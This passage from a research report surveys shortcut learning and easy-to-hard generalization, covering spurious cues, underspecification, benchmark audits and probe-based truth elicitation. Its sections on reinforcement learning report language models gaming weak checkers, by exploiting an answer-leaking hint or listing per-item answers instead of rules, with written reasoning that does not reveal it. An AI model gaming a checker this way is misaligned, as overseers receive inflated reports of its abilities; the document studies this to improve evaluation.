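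Linear models had very little bias on the data that Hermann and colleagues generated. Both features are sometimes wrong in that data, so only one weighting is best, and a linear classifier can find it whatever the scale of the features. In the worked case, both features are perfect on the easy items, so countless pairs of weights fit equally well and the size of the features determines which pair is learned. Nonlinear networks did not reliably find the best weighting on the generated data. The researchers also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that availability causes no bias in two-layer linear networks but does in two-layer networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type.

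In pictures, a feature can be more available to a network when it covers a larger area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture and used the colour of each shape as a feature. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on its colour, even if the square's colour was a better guide to the label. They suggest that this may be why networks use backgrounds, since a field usually takes up more of a photograph than the cow does.

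A very small cue can also work as a shortcut. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every training picture of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. All pictures of a class got the same colour at the same position, chosen to stand out from the original pictures. The researchers wanted to stop others from training on people's photographs without permission. A network trained on the altered pictures got 15.56% of unaltered test pictures right, compared with 94.01% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the altered pixels among the pictures, the network's answer matched the pixel's class 72% of the time. Even a network that had already learned to classify the normal pictures learned the shortcut after further training on the altered ones.

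Wen and colleagues show that the form of the input can determine which rule a network learns. They trained a small network on values of x between 0 and 1, with noisy labels from the function 1.5x⁵ + 2x. The function 1.5x⁴ + 2x is almost the same in that range but very different between 1 and 2. When the network also received x⁴ as an input, it learned the wrong function. Its typical error between 1 and 2 was 0.26 against the wrong function and 9.06 against the right one. When the extra input was x⁵ instead, it learned the right function, with an error of 0.24. Neither input added information, since both can be computed from x.

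### Equal scores, different rules

Chance can affect which rule a network learns, as can the training data and the type of network. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data.

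The worked case illustrates this if w_c starts at 50 instead of zero. The classifier is then confident and correct on every easy item before training starts, so training hardly changes the weights. After 10,000 steps with a step size of 1, it still gets every hard item right, while the classifier that started from zero gets half of them wrong. Both score 100% on easy items, and the only difference in their setup is the arbitrary starting value of w_c.

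Real networks start from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues compared models that differed only in choices such as the seed, using stress tests to check behaviour that ordinary held-out data don't cover. Some stress tests score subgroups of items separately. Others use out-of-distribution data, such as photographs with added noise, or change one detail of an item and check whether the answer changes as it should. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models with equivalent held-out accuracy behaved differently under stress tests.

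Some shortcuts have a cause other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The marks reflect the doctors' judgement, so using them improves accuracy on pictures from the same clinics. Retraining with a new seed would probably produce the same flaw, whereas under an underspecified procedure it might produce a different flaw or none.

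A stress test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, and an examiner has to repeat the test if the developer retrains the model, even on the same data. A developer could also train several models and keep the one that does best on hard items, perhaps without losing any accuracy on easy ones.

### When the average hides the failures

A shortcut can also fail on so few items that the overall score hardly changes. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that makes this easy to study. It consists of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land, which gives four groups. Most birds in the training pictures have the matching background, and researchers can change the backgrounds and the size of each group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

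Pezeshki and colleagues report results for a network that has to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Hair colour is correlated with gender in these photographs, and only 1,387 of the roughly 162,000 training pictures (0.85%) show blond men. After standard training, the network classified 94.61% of all test pictures correctly, but only 40.35% of those showing blond men, the worst group. If blond men are equally rare in the test set, getting 60% of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

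The penalty on confident outputs raised worst-group accuracy to 83.24% and lowered the average to 91.64%. Group DRO, which trains mainly on whichever group the network is currently worst at, reached 87.78% in the worst group and 91.76% on average. It requires someone to know the cue in advance and label the groups. Anyone who compared only the averages would choose the standard network, which does by far the worst on blond men.

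### Three earlier experiments on reasoning

In reasoning tasks, "hard" often means needing more steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studies tasks that seem to need one step per symbol. Each task is to simulate an automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols in order and updates its state after each one, like a light switch that flips at every 1 and stays put at every 0. The paper proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can often replace an automaton's T steps with far fewer layers that process all the symbols at once. It also reports that gradient training finds such solutions.

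These are shortcuts in computation, and they don't necessarily fail on hard items. For example, counting the 1s and checking whether the total is even gives the state of the switch without having to track it, and this works for sequences of any length. A network's fast method may also be exact, or it may only work on sequences like those in training. Finding out requires a test on longer or unusual sequences.

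*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) reports that BERT, a language model from 2018, learned to solve logic puzzles with high accuracy on items from the training distribution but failed on items from elsewhere in the same problem space. The paper attributes this to statistical features that give away much of the answer. For example, when a puzzle has more rules, it is more likely that some chain of rules proves a given statement. This cue follows from the logic itself rather than from careless dataset design. The paper adds that such features can be countless and very complicated, so removing them from the training data is hard.

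*Faith and Fate* (2023) tests language models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, on multiplication, Einstein's puzzle (working out who lives in which house from a list of clues) and a dynamic programming problem, which is solved by combining solutions to smaller problems. It also looks for surface patterns that let a model get part of an answer right without the full calculation. In multiplication, the last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so 4,317 × 2,958 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56.

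The paper also analyses how errors build up over many steps, which offers another explanation for failures on hard items. A model that uses the right method and gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, will solve about 90% of five-step problems but only 36% of fifty-step problems, even though it uses no shortcut. To tell the two explanations apart, an examiner has to check whether the errors follow the cue.

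These experiments are of historical interest and can't be used to judge what current models can do. On a more recent set of logic puzzles, described below, GPT-4o (2024) solved 1% of the hardest group and GPT-5 (2025) solved 50%.

### A hidden hint that raises the reward

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many language models to reason. The model writes an answer, an automatic checker gives it a reward if the answer is correct, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The checker usually tests only the final answer, so any method that produces the right one earns the reward.

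Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, built a shortcut into training by numbering each maths problem with its own answer, so a problem whose answer is 39 became question 39. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on these problems until its reward exceeded that of a copy trained without this hint. The model then failed when they removed the hint or made it misleading.

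One of their examples shows that training on the hint can lead a model to give a wrong answer even when it can still solve the problem. In a class of 93 pupils, 70 take maths, 54 take a language and everyone takes at least one of the two, so 70 + 54 − 93 = 31 take both and 39 take only maths. Without the hint, the model correctly worked out 39. It then wrote that 28 would better fit the options "typically provided in such problems" and answered 28, although the problem offered no options.

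In another version, the researchers changed the checker so that it also accepted any answer divisible by 5. On one problem, the model correctly found the two parts of the sum, 1 and 15, but gave 15 as the total.

Reading the model's written reasoning did not reliably show whether it had used the hint. Zhang and colleagues did better by interrupting the reasoning at several points and measuring how strongly the model already favoured one answer. Models that used the hint tended to settle on an answer early. On the maths problems, this measure scored 0.87 at separating hint users from real solvers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. This may include some ordinary slips, because a model that is unsure of a problem can get it right once and wrong the next time.

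The maths problems were all fairly difficult, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model used the hint more on hard problems than on easy ones.

### Shortcuts that become more common on harder tasks

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains, some going east and some going west, and asked for a rule that explains the direction, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the answers for individual trains, such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east". A checker that only tests whether the output labels the given trains correctly will accept such a list, but the list can't be used to classify new trains.

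To catch outputs that only listed names, the researchers checked each output a second time after renaming all the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. The tasks came in four groups of 250, ordered by complexity from basic to hard, and the models solved fewer in each harder group. The table gives results for five models, with shortcut counts converted to percentages.

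| Model | Easy group: real rule / shortcut | Medium group: real rule / shortcut | Hard group: real rule / shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 60% / 0.4% | 11% / 1% | 2% / 3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 74% / 15% | 12% / 59% | 3% / 74% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 100% / 0.4% | 74% / 9% | 44% / 24% |
| GPT-5 | 100% / 0% | 77% / 1% | 50% / 0.4% |

Shortcut use rose sharply with difficulty. Across all the models tested, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the tasks and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap version of GPT-5, produced about three quarters of the total, but the increase remains without it, from 4 to 128. GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts when given more computation, going from none at its lowest reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, although it also found many more real rules.

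An examiner who used only the first check would conclude that GPT-5 nano solves 77% of the hard tasks and GPT-5 solves 50%, but GPT-5 nano finds a real rule in 3% of those tasks.

These models switch methods as tasks get harder, unlike the network that recognises cows by the grass, which uses the same rule on every item. GPT-5 mini at high effort found real rules for all the tasks in the basic group and nearly all in the easy group, and listed answers mainly on harder tasks. An examiner who checked how it solved the easy tasks would correctly conclude that it used the intended method there, but would be wrong to assume it did the same on the hard ones.

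Helff and colleagues think models list answers when a rule is too hard to find. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 failed to find a rule in half of the hard tasks yet almost never listed answers. Helff and colleagues also argue that the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, because models trained without it used no shortcuts. The evidence from existing models is mixed. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo-3 models trained with a checker also used no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training, used 13.

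Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a smaller OLMo-3 model on the tasks about trains for about 500 steps, one with the weak checker and one with the strict checker, which renames the trains. With the weak checker, the rewards under the two checks began to diverge after about 250 steps, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the strict checker, the gap stayed close to zero. A weak checker can therefore cause the behaviour, at least in a model of this size and on this type of task.

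### How common natural shortcuts are

Experiments with built-in shortcuts can measure what a shortcut does to a model, but not how often shortcuts occur in practice, because the researchers add the cue themselves and set its strength and how often it agrees with the label. Wu and colleagues, for example, searched for the pixel that would stand out most. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, let 70% of their training items follow a shortcut, such as looking only at the first of two numbers to judge whether their sum is at least 10. Standard training then gave an average accuracy of 68.8% on three tasks of this kind, but the result would probably have changed if a different share of the items had followed the shortcut.

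Networks may be less likely to rely on natural cues than on built-in ones. Many natural cues are probably weak, and large training sets may contain enough items that conflict with them to make a network learn something better, as a single such item eventually does in the worked case. Natural cues may also be harder to deal with, because nobody knows what they are and there can be very many of them, as in the logic puzzles. Most of the experiments cover a narrow range of tasks. A survey of the field, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), calls for more work on complex shortcuts, on tasks other than classification and on data other than images.

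The experiments therefore can't supply the starting share of shortcut users, which was 45% for networks in the example with three kinds of solver. They make a share of zero implausible and identify conditions that raise it, such as a cue that is easy to extract, a lack of training items that conflict with the cue, or a checker that accepts the wrong method. Estimating the share for a real test requires looking for cues in its items and measuring how models do when those cues point to the wrong answer.

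## Experiments that train on easy items and test on hard ones

Experiments with built-in shortcuts show what can go wrong when easy items fit two rules equally well. To see how often this happens with ordinary questions, researchers train a model on easy items and test it on hard ones whose answers they know. If the model does well on the hard items, they call this easy-to-hard generalization.

An examiner with gold items tests a model rather than training it, but also needs to know whether success on easy items carries over to hard ones.

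### Easy examples almost as useful as hard ones

Hase and colleagues ran this experiment on four sets of questions. ARC contains school science questions for grades 3 to 8. The MMLU questions they used cover five science and maths subjects at high-school and college level. StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K contains school maths word problems. The main model was Llama 2 70B, a 2023 language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

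They split each set into easy and hard items in several ways. When they split by school grade, ARC questions for grades 3 to 5 were easy and those for grade 8 were hard. When they split by number of solution steps, GSM8K problems with two or three steps were easy and those with six to eleven were hard. Six of their seven measures reflect how hard an item is for people, and the seventh reflects how hard it was for four smaller models.

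The experiments used three training methods. In-context learning puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading an item. QLoRA is a low-memory form of fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model. The probe and QLoRA used 160 examples each.

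To compare easy with hard training data, they computed

share of gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained),

where each term is accuracy on hard test items: after training on easy items, after training on hard items, or with no training examples at all. If the untrained model gets 50% of the hard items right, the hard-trained one 60% and the easy-trained one 58%, easy training has recovered 80% of the gap. The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B with in-context learning.

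| Items | Easy and hard split by | Share recovered | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | ±10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC | Cognitive skill required | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA | Number of facts to combine | 72% | ±93 |
| GSM8K | Number of steps | 79% | ±60 |

Hase and colleagues summarize this as a recovery of 70% to 100%. The ARC results support that range well, but the others are much less certain. On MMLU and StrategyQA, the researchers couldn't rule out at the usual 5% level that easy examples recovered nothing (p = 0.08 for both). The margins of error are wide partly because the gap is small, and dividing by a small gap magnifies any noise. For example, when the researchers trained and tested on MMLU questions of mixed difficulty, in-context learning raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%.

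A high share also doesn't mean that the model is good at hard items. If training on easy items and training on hard items both lead to 55% accuracy on hard items, the share is 100%, but the model still gets almost half of the hard items wrong. The share can help a developer decide which items to label for training, but an examiner deciding whether to trust the model's answers needs the accuracy itself.

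When hard items cost twice as much to label, training linear probes on easy items gave better accuracy on hard test items more often than not for the same budget. Easy data also did better on the MMLU questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, which are plausible error rates for specialised subjects.

The benefit shrank when the difference in difficulty was very large. In a test on college science questions, in-context examples from grade 8 recovered 74% of the gap and examples from grade 3 recovered 57%.

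### What ten easy examples can teach

Ten school science questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples instead draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. They say they don't claim to have taught the models entirely new skills.

In the worked case with two features, a classifier that started with a large weight on the true feature kept it while training on easy items, and got every hard item right. A pretrained language model may likewise start with the intended solution already in place. A network that starts from random weights doesn't have this advantage, and neither does a language model on a task that its pretraining didn't cover, so the experimental result may not apply to them.

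Much of the gain from examples may come from showing the model what form an answer should take, especially on GSM8K. Llama 2 70B got 4.8% of GSM8K problems right without examples and 56.2% with eight examples of mixed difficulty, and eight examples seem unlikely to have taught it that much arithmetic. But format isn't the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also wrote prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format as the MMLU and StrategyQA items. If only format mattered, every prompt should have worked equally well, but accuracy on hard items depended on how hard the examples were. In three of four comparisons, the best prompt was significantly better than the others.

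Contamination could also produce a high share. Hase and colleagues could not check whether the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. If a model has memorised the answers to the hard items, easy and hard examples might both prompt it to recall them, and the two kinds of training would look equally good.

### A reward model trained on easier problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on easy problems works better for judging answers than for producing them. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems that comes sorted into five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They used the 7 and 34 billion parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics.

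The researchers first fine-tuned the models on worked solutions to easy problems. They then trained reward models, which score solutions, on easy problems only. Some reward models score each step, some score the correctness of the whole solution, and some do both. The researchers used the scores to choose among many solutions to the same problem and as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The table gives the 7B model's accuracy on the hard test problems, with one column for each set of worked solutions (PRM800K and MetaMath).

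| Training | PRM800K | MetaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all levels | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Fine-tuned on hard problems | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuned on easy problems | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 14.1% | 15.3% |
| Or on all problems, with the easy-trained reward model | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Or on all problems, rewarding correct final answers | 10.7% | 13.4% |

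Fine-tuning on easy problems was about as good as fine-tuning on hard ones. The percentages are consistent with 262 hard test problems, which means the two differ by two problems in one column and one in the other. But all of these models got more than 80% of the hard problems wrong, so easy data can be nearly as useful as hard data without making a model reliable.

Sun and colleagues don't tabulate an untrained baseline for the hard problems alone. On test problems of all levels, the 7B model got 14.0% right when prompted with a few easy PRM800K examples, 19.8% after fine-tuning on the easy solutions and 20.6% after fine-tuning on both easy and hard solutions.

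The best-known result in "Easy-to-Hard Generalization" is that a 7B model with human supervision only on easy problems got 34.0% of all test problems right, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on every level. Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning with the reward model was on easy problems. With PRM800K, it raised the number of correct answers from 99 to 147 out of 500, but only 7 of the 48 additional correct answers were on hard problems. With MetaMath, 3 of the 26 additional correct answers were on hard problems.

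The reward model's scores on hard problems contributed even less. Reinforcement learning on easy problems alone, without the reward model, did almost as well on the hard ones. With a different learning algorithm, adding hard problems scored by the reward model lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. In the main experiment, however, the easy-trained reward model gave better results than the correct final answers to the hard problems, perhaps because it also scored the steps.

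The evidence is better for using the reward model to choose among solutions. Sun and colleagues generated many solutions to each problem and held a vote, weighting each solution by the reward model's score. They report that this beat an ordinary majority vote, and by more on hard problems than on easy ones. In one level 5 problem, a robot travels a kilometre in 2.5 hours and crosses a hallway in 90 seconds, and the solver must find the hallway's length. The most common answer, with 139 votes, was 36 metres, from a solution that had mixed up hours and seconds. The correct answer, 10 metres, had only 99 votes but won by 23.7 to 11.3 after weighting.

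They repeated the experiment with programming problems, using a 34B model and a reward model trained on introductory problems. On the harder interview problems, choosing the program that the reward model scored highest out of 16 solved 10.7% of problems, compared with 6.0% for a single attempt. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 18.3% of these problems, so the reward model picked a correct program about 58% of the time when there was one, compared with 68% for introductory problems. Part of this drop is expected even if the reward model judges both kinds of problem equally well, because fewer of the 16 programs are correct on harder problems.

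### When models determine what counts as hard

Kordi and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion after sorting items by their difficulty for models. Using Rasch difficulties estimated from thousands of models' answers, they divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They then fine-tuned a model on one group, tested it on the other nine, and compared its scores with those it had before fine-tuning. They did this with seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

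The gains were mostly limited to groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest group helped with neighbouring groups, but the benefit quickly faded in the harder half. On some benchmarks, accuracy on distant groups fell below that of the untrained model. Models trained on the hardest items of BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, also got worse at easy ones. Training on any group barely improved accuracy on ARC. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved moderately, but Llama models hardly improved for most groups.

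The difficulty ranking seems sound. It barely changed when Kordi and colleagues estimated it from a random quarter of the models. Newer Qwen 3 models, which were not used to estimate it, also did worse on the groups ranked as harder. Mislabelled items can look hard because correct answers to them are marked wrong, but a manual check found only five such items in the hardest group of GSM8K, less than 4% of the group.

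The transfer results are harder to interpret because some groups are small. MuSR, a set of puzzles in story form, has about 76 items per group, so an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. MMLU-Pro, with about 1,200 items per group, provides much firmer evidence. The results also exclude training and testing on the same group, since the items would be identical. Without a model trained on equally hard items, the share of the gap recovered can't be calculated.

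### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they use "easy" in different senses. If human and model difficulty are unrelated, items that are easy for people will range from easy to hard for models. Training on these items would then include some that are hard for the model, which would make transfer to the "hard" set look better than it is.

The correlations that Kordi and colleagues report suggest that the number of reasoning steps and answer length track model difficulty better on some benchmarks than on others. On GSM8K, the number of steps has a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty, so a split by steps separates items that are easier for models from harder ones. On MATH, that correlation is −0.08. Of the measures compared, answer length agreed best with model difficulty on MATH, but its correlation on MMLU-Pro is −0.28, meaning that items with longer answers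 tend to be easier for models.

The choice of measure can't fully explain the results, however. Hase and colleagues found that, on nearly all their measures, accuracy fell as items became harder for people, so their hard sets were also harder for the model, at least on average. Recovery also remained high when they used the difficulty measure based on smaller models.

Coarse splits probably also account for some of the disagreement. For several measures, Hase and colleagues took the lowest 30% of the scale as easy and the highest 30% as hard, which combines moderate differences in difficulty with extreme ones. Kordi and colleagues can separately measure transfer from the easiest tenth to the hardest tenth. Hase and colleagues also found less transfer when they used a very wide gap, from grade 3 to college.

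A third difference is the state of the models before they were trained on easy items. The main model of Hase and colleagues had only been pretrained, and it often needed examples before its answers reflected its knowledge. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions. If easy examples mainly draw out existing knowledge, such models have less to gain from them. Zero transfer, as on ARC, may only mean that the examples had no more knowledge to draw out.

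Fine-tuning can also hurt performance for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the solutions supplied with MATH, all of them became significantly worse, so the researchers had to use solutions written by the models instead. Unfamiliar wording may also cause some of the other drops below the baseline. But it wouldn't by itself explain why the losses grow with the gap in difficulty, unless easy and hard items are also worded differently.

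Which result matters more to an examiner depends on how they chose the gold items. If they chose items that are easy for people to label, the set will usually include some that are hard for models, so the more favourable result is the closer match. If they kept the items on which a model was most confident, the set is probably easy for models, and the gap is more worrying.

### Whether hard training items are better

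Other studies disagree about whether developers should train on easy items. As Kordi and colleagues summarise them, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that hard data made models more consistent than easy data did, and Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) got the best results from reinforcement learning on the hardest examples. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) found that models did best when training and test items were similarly difficult. This last study also used model answers to estimate difficulty, but selected models whose rankings agreed with human ratings.

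Sun and colleagues' 7B model got 9.2% of hard problems right after reinforcement learning on hard problems and 14.1% after the same training on easy ones. This seems to conflict with the advice to train on the hardest examples, but the two may be compatible. A model learns little from a problem it always solves or never solves, because the reward doesn't vary. The hard MATH problems were mostly beyond the 7B model, so it would rarely have earned a reward on them. The same problems might be the most useful ones for a stronger model.

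### Picking out true statements

None of these studies checked whether a model trained on easy items relied on a surface cue. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares methods for getting a language model to separate true statements from false ones when nobody can label the statements of interest. One method trains a linear probe on an easy labelled dataset and applies it to harder material. The others use no correct labels and look for patterns in the model's activations or earlier answers.

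The easy dataset consists of statements that one number is larger than another. The researchers put each statement to the model in two versions, one followed by a positive answer such as "True" and one by a negative answer such as "False", and recorded the activations φ⁺ and φ⁻. After subtracting the average activation for each kind of answer, the probe computes

truth score = w·(φ⁺ − φ⁻),

where training on the easy labels determines the weights w. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, answering without any written reasoning.

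Number comparisons don't show what such a probe has learned. "Nine is larger than four" is true, but it is also what most people believe and what a teacher would say. A probe that responds to any of these properties will get the easy items right. These properties differ on harder questions, where a common belief may be false or a teacher may be mistaken.

In the first test, the probe and the other methods had to pick the correct solution to a GSM8K problem from a pair. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to the pair, choosing at random which solution it would favour. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points with the sycophancy feature, where the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra punctuation, and within 2 points when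 the feature was a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most harm because it was the most salient feature to the model.

The researchers also used data in which the competing feature occurs naturally. LIAR is a set of political claims labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a claim was factually correct, the easy-trained probe and nearly all the other methods gave answers that matched the claim's political leaning better than its correctness. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes. In another dataset, the researchers asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. All but one method gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

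A shortcut would explain these failures, but they could have other causes. An 8B model may not contain the information needed to tell whether many of the political claims are true, in which case a probe couldn't find it. The training and test data also differ in both subject and difficulty. Hase and colleagues trained on easy questions of the same kind as the hard ones, and moving from number comparisons to politics is a much bigger change. Adding more easy datasets made little difference in a preliminary test on GSM8K.

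### Rare cases and questions without answers

Easy labels did have an advantage when one kind of item was rare. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could tell safe sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malicious software. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

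When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, none of the methods that learned from those sequences scored above 0.75. The probe trained on easy items doesn't use those sequences, so the imbalance can't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. Whether training on easy items carries over to hard ones can therefore depend on the model, even when the easy items and the test stay the same.

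The command data contain a surface cue, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A method could in principle gain some accuracy by recognising that model's style. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog summary of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also attribute the unsupervised methods' poor results on balanced data to salient features such as answer length.

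The last test mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give extreme truth scores to the maths solutions and middling ones to the opinions. The researchers measured this with

relative confidence = ½·Var(G) / Var(X),

where G stands for the scores on maths, X for the scores in an equal mixture of maths and opinions, and Var for their variance, a measure of spread. The result is close to 100% if the opinions all get scores near the maths average, and 50% if both kinds of item have the same distribution of scores. Every method without access to correct labels for the mixture, including the easy-trained probe, stayed below 60%, although some were good at ranking the maths solutions. As Canavan and colleagues explain, one method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

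The researchers tried combining labels for easy items with unsupervised training, and combining many probes. Each approach helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The researchers did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, so the results don't directly contradict the success of fine-tuning in the earlier studies.

### Why nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had correct labels for the test items. Suppose nobody could check the political claims. Someone who trained the probe on number comparisons would first test it on more number comparisons, where political leaning plays no part, and it could do very well. They would then use the probe to sort answers by factual correctness, but it would sort them largely by political leaning.

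The other available checks might not help. The probe's confidence is a poor guide because the methods confidently scored opinions with no right answer. Consistency is no better, because a sound method should give opposite answers to a claim and its negation, but so would a method that classifies claims by political leaning whenever negating the claim also reverses its politics. Good results on a standard benchmark would be falsely reassuring if the benchmark had no feature as salient as politics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could stay hidden until it causes serious harm.

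Someone who suspects a particular cue can still test for it without knowing the right answers. They can ask the model each hard question twice, with the professor favouring the first solution one time and the second solution the other, and count how often the model's choice changes. Since the correct solution is the same both times, every change is due to the professor. This is harder with political leaning, because changing the politics of a claim usually changes its meaning, and with it the right answer.

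## Audits of benchmarks for surface cues

Researchers who build a shortcut into the training data know which cue to test for. On an ordinary benchmark nobody planted a cue, so an auditor has to find out whether there is one. A full audit has four steps:

1. Remove the part of each item that a solver needs to work out the answer, and see how often a simple program can still give the right label.
2. Look for the features, such as particular words, that make this possible.
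3. Divide the test items into those the simple program gets right and those it gets wrong, and compare a full model's accuracy on the two groups.
4. Write new items on which the cue gives the wrong answer, and test the model on them.

Removing text and searching for telltale words can show that a benchmark contains a cue, but the auditor has to test a model directly to learn whether it uses that cue.

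### Judging a pair of sentences from one of them

Many early audits dealt with natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). To build SNLI, a large benchmark for this task, researchers showed photo captions to crowd workers. For each caption, the workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

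In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. The question makes no sense without the premise, but the classifier still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later benchmark with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

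To find the words responsible, the researchers calculated

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ],

which is zero if a word is unrelated to a label and positive if the two occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody", "no" and "never" went with contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. "Tall", "sad" and "because" went with the neutral label, since an easy way to write a sentence that might be true is to add a detail. Length helped too. Half of the neutral hypotheses had nine or more words, while 60% of the implied ones had seven or fewer. Even the most telling words were fairly rare, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues.

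Workers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the example of a true sentence for a caption about two dogs running through a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with the label for true sentences.

Items written by a language model can also contain surface cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses. The classifier got 72% of SNLI items right and 88% of items written by GPT-4.

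### The easy and hard parts of SNLI

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "Easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong. These groups roughly correspond to this report's cue-aligned and cue-conflicting items. The labels do not indicate how difficult the items are for people. The researchers retrained three of the best models of the time on the full pairs and tested them on both groups.

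| Model | SNLI: all / Easy / Hard | MultiNLI (matched): all / Easy / Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% / 92.4% / 69.4% | 72.0% / 85.3% / 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% / 92.6% / 71.3% | 74.1% / 86.2% / 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% / 93.4% / 72.7% | 77.0% / 87.6% / 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the cues, partly because the models got most of their correct answers on Easy items. But two thirds of the SNLI test items are Easy, so even a perfect model would get two thirds of its correct answers on them, compared with 72% for DIIN.

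The gap between the groups is better evidence. A model that used only the classifier's cues would get every Hard item wrong, and DIIN got 72.7% of them right. Suppose that DIIN follows the cues on a share s of the items and answers the rest with the same accuracy a in both groups. Then

Easy accuracy = s + (1 − s)·a and Hard accuracy = (1 − s)·a.

Subtracting gives s = 20.7%, so a = 91.7%. By this estimate, the model followed the cues on about a fifth of the items. That is probably too high, because the calculation attributes the whole gap to the cues. If a worker mislabelled an item, the cues will often point to the correct label, which puts the item in the Hard group. Such items lower even a good model's accuracy on that group.

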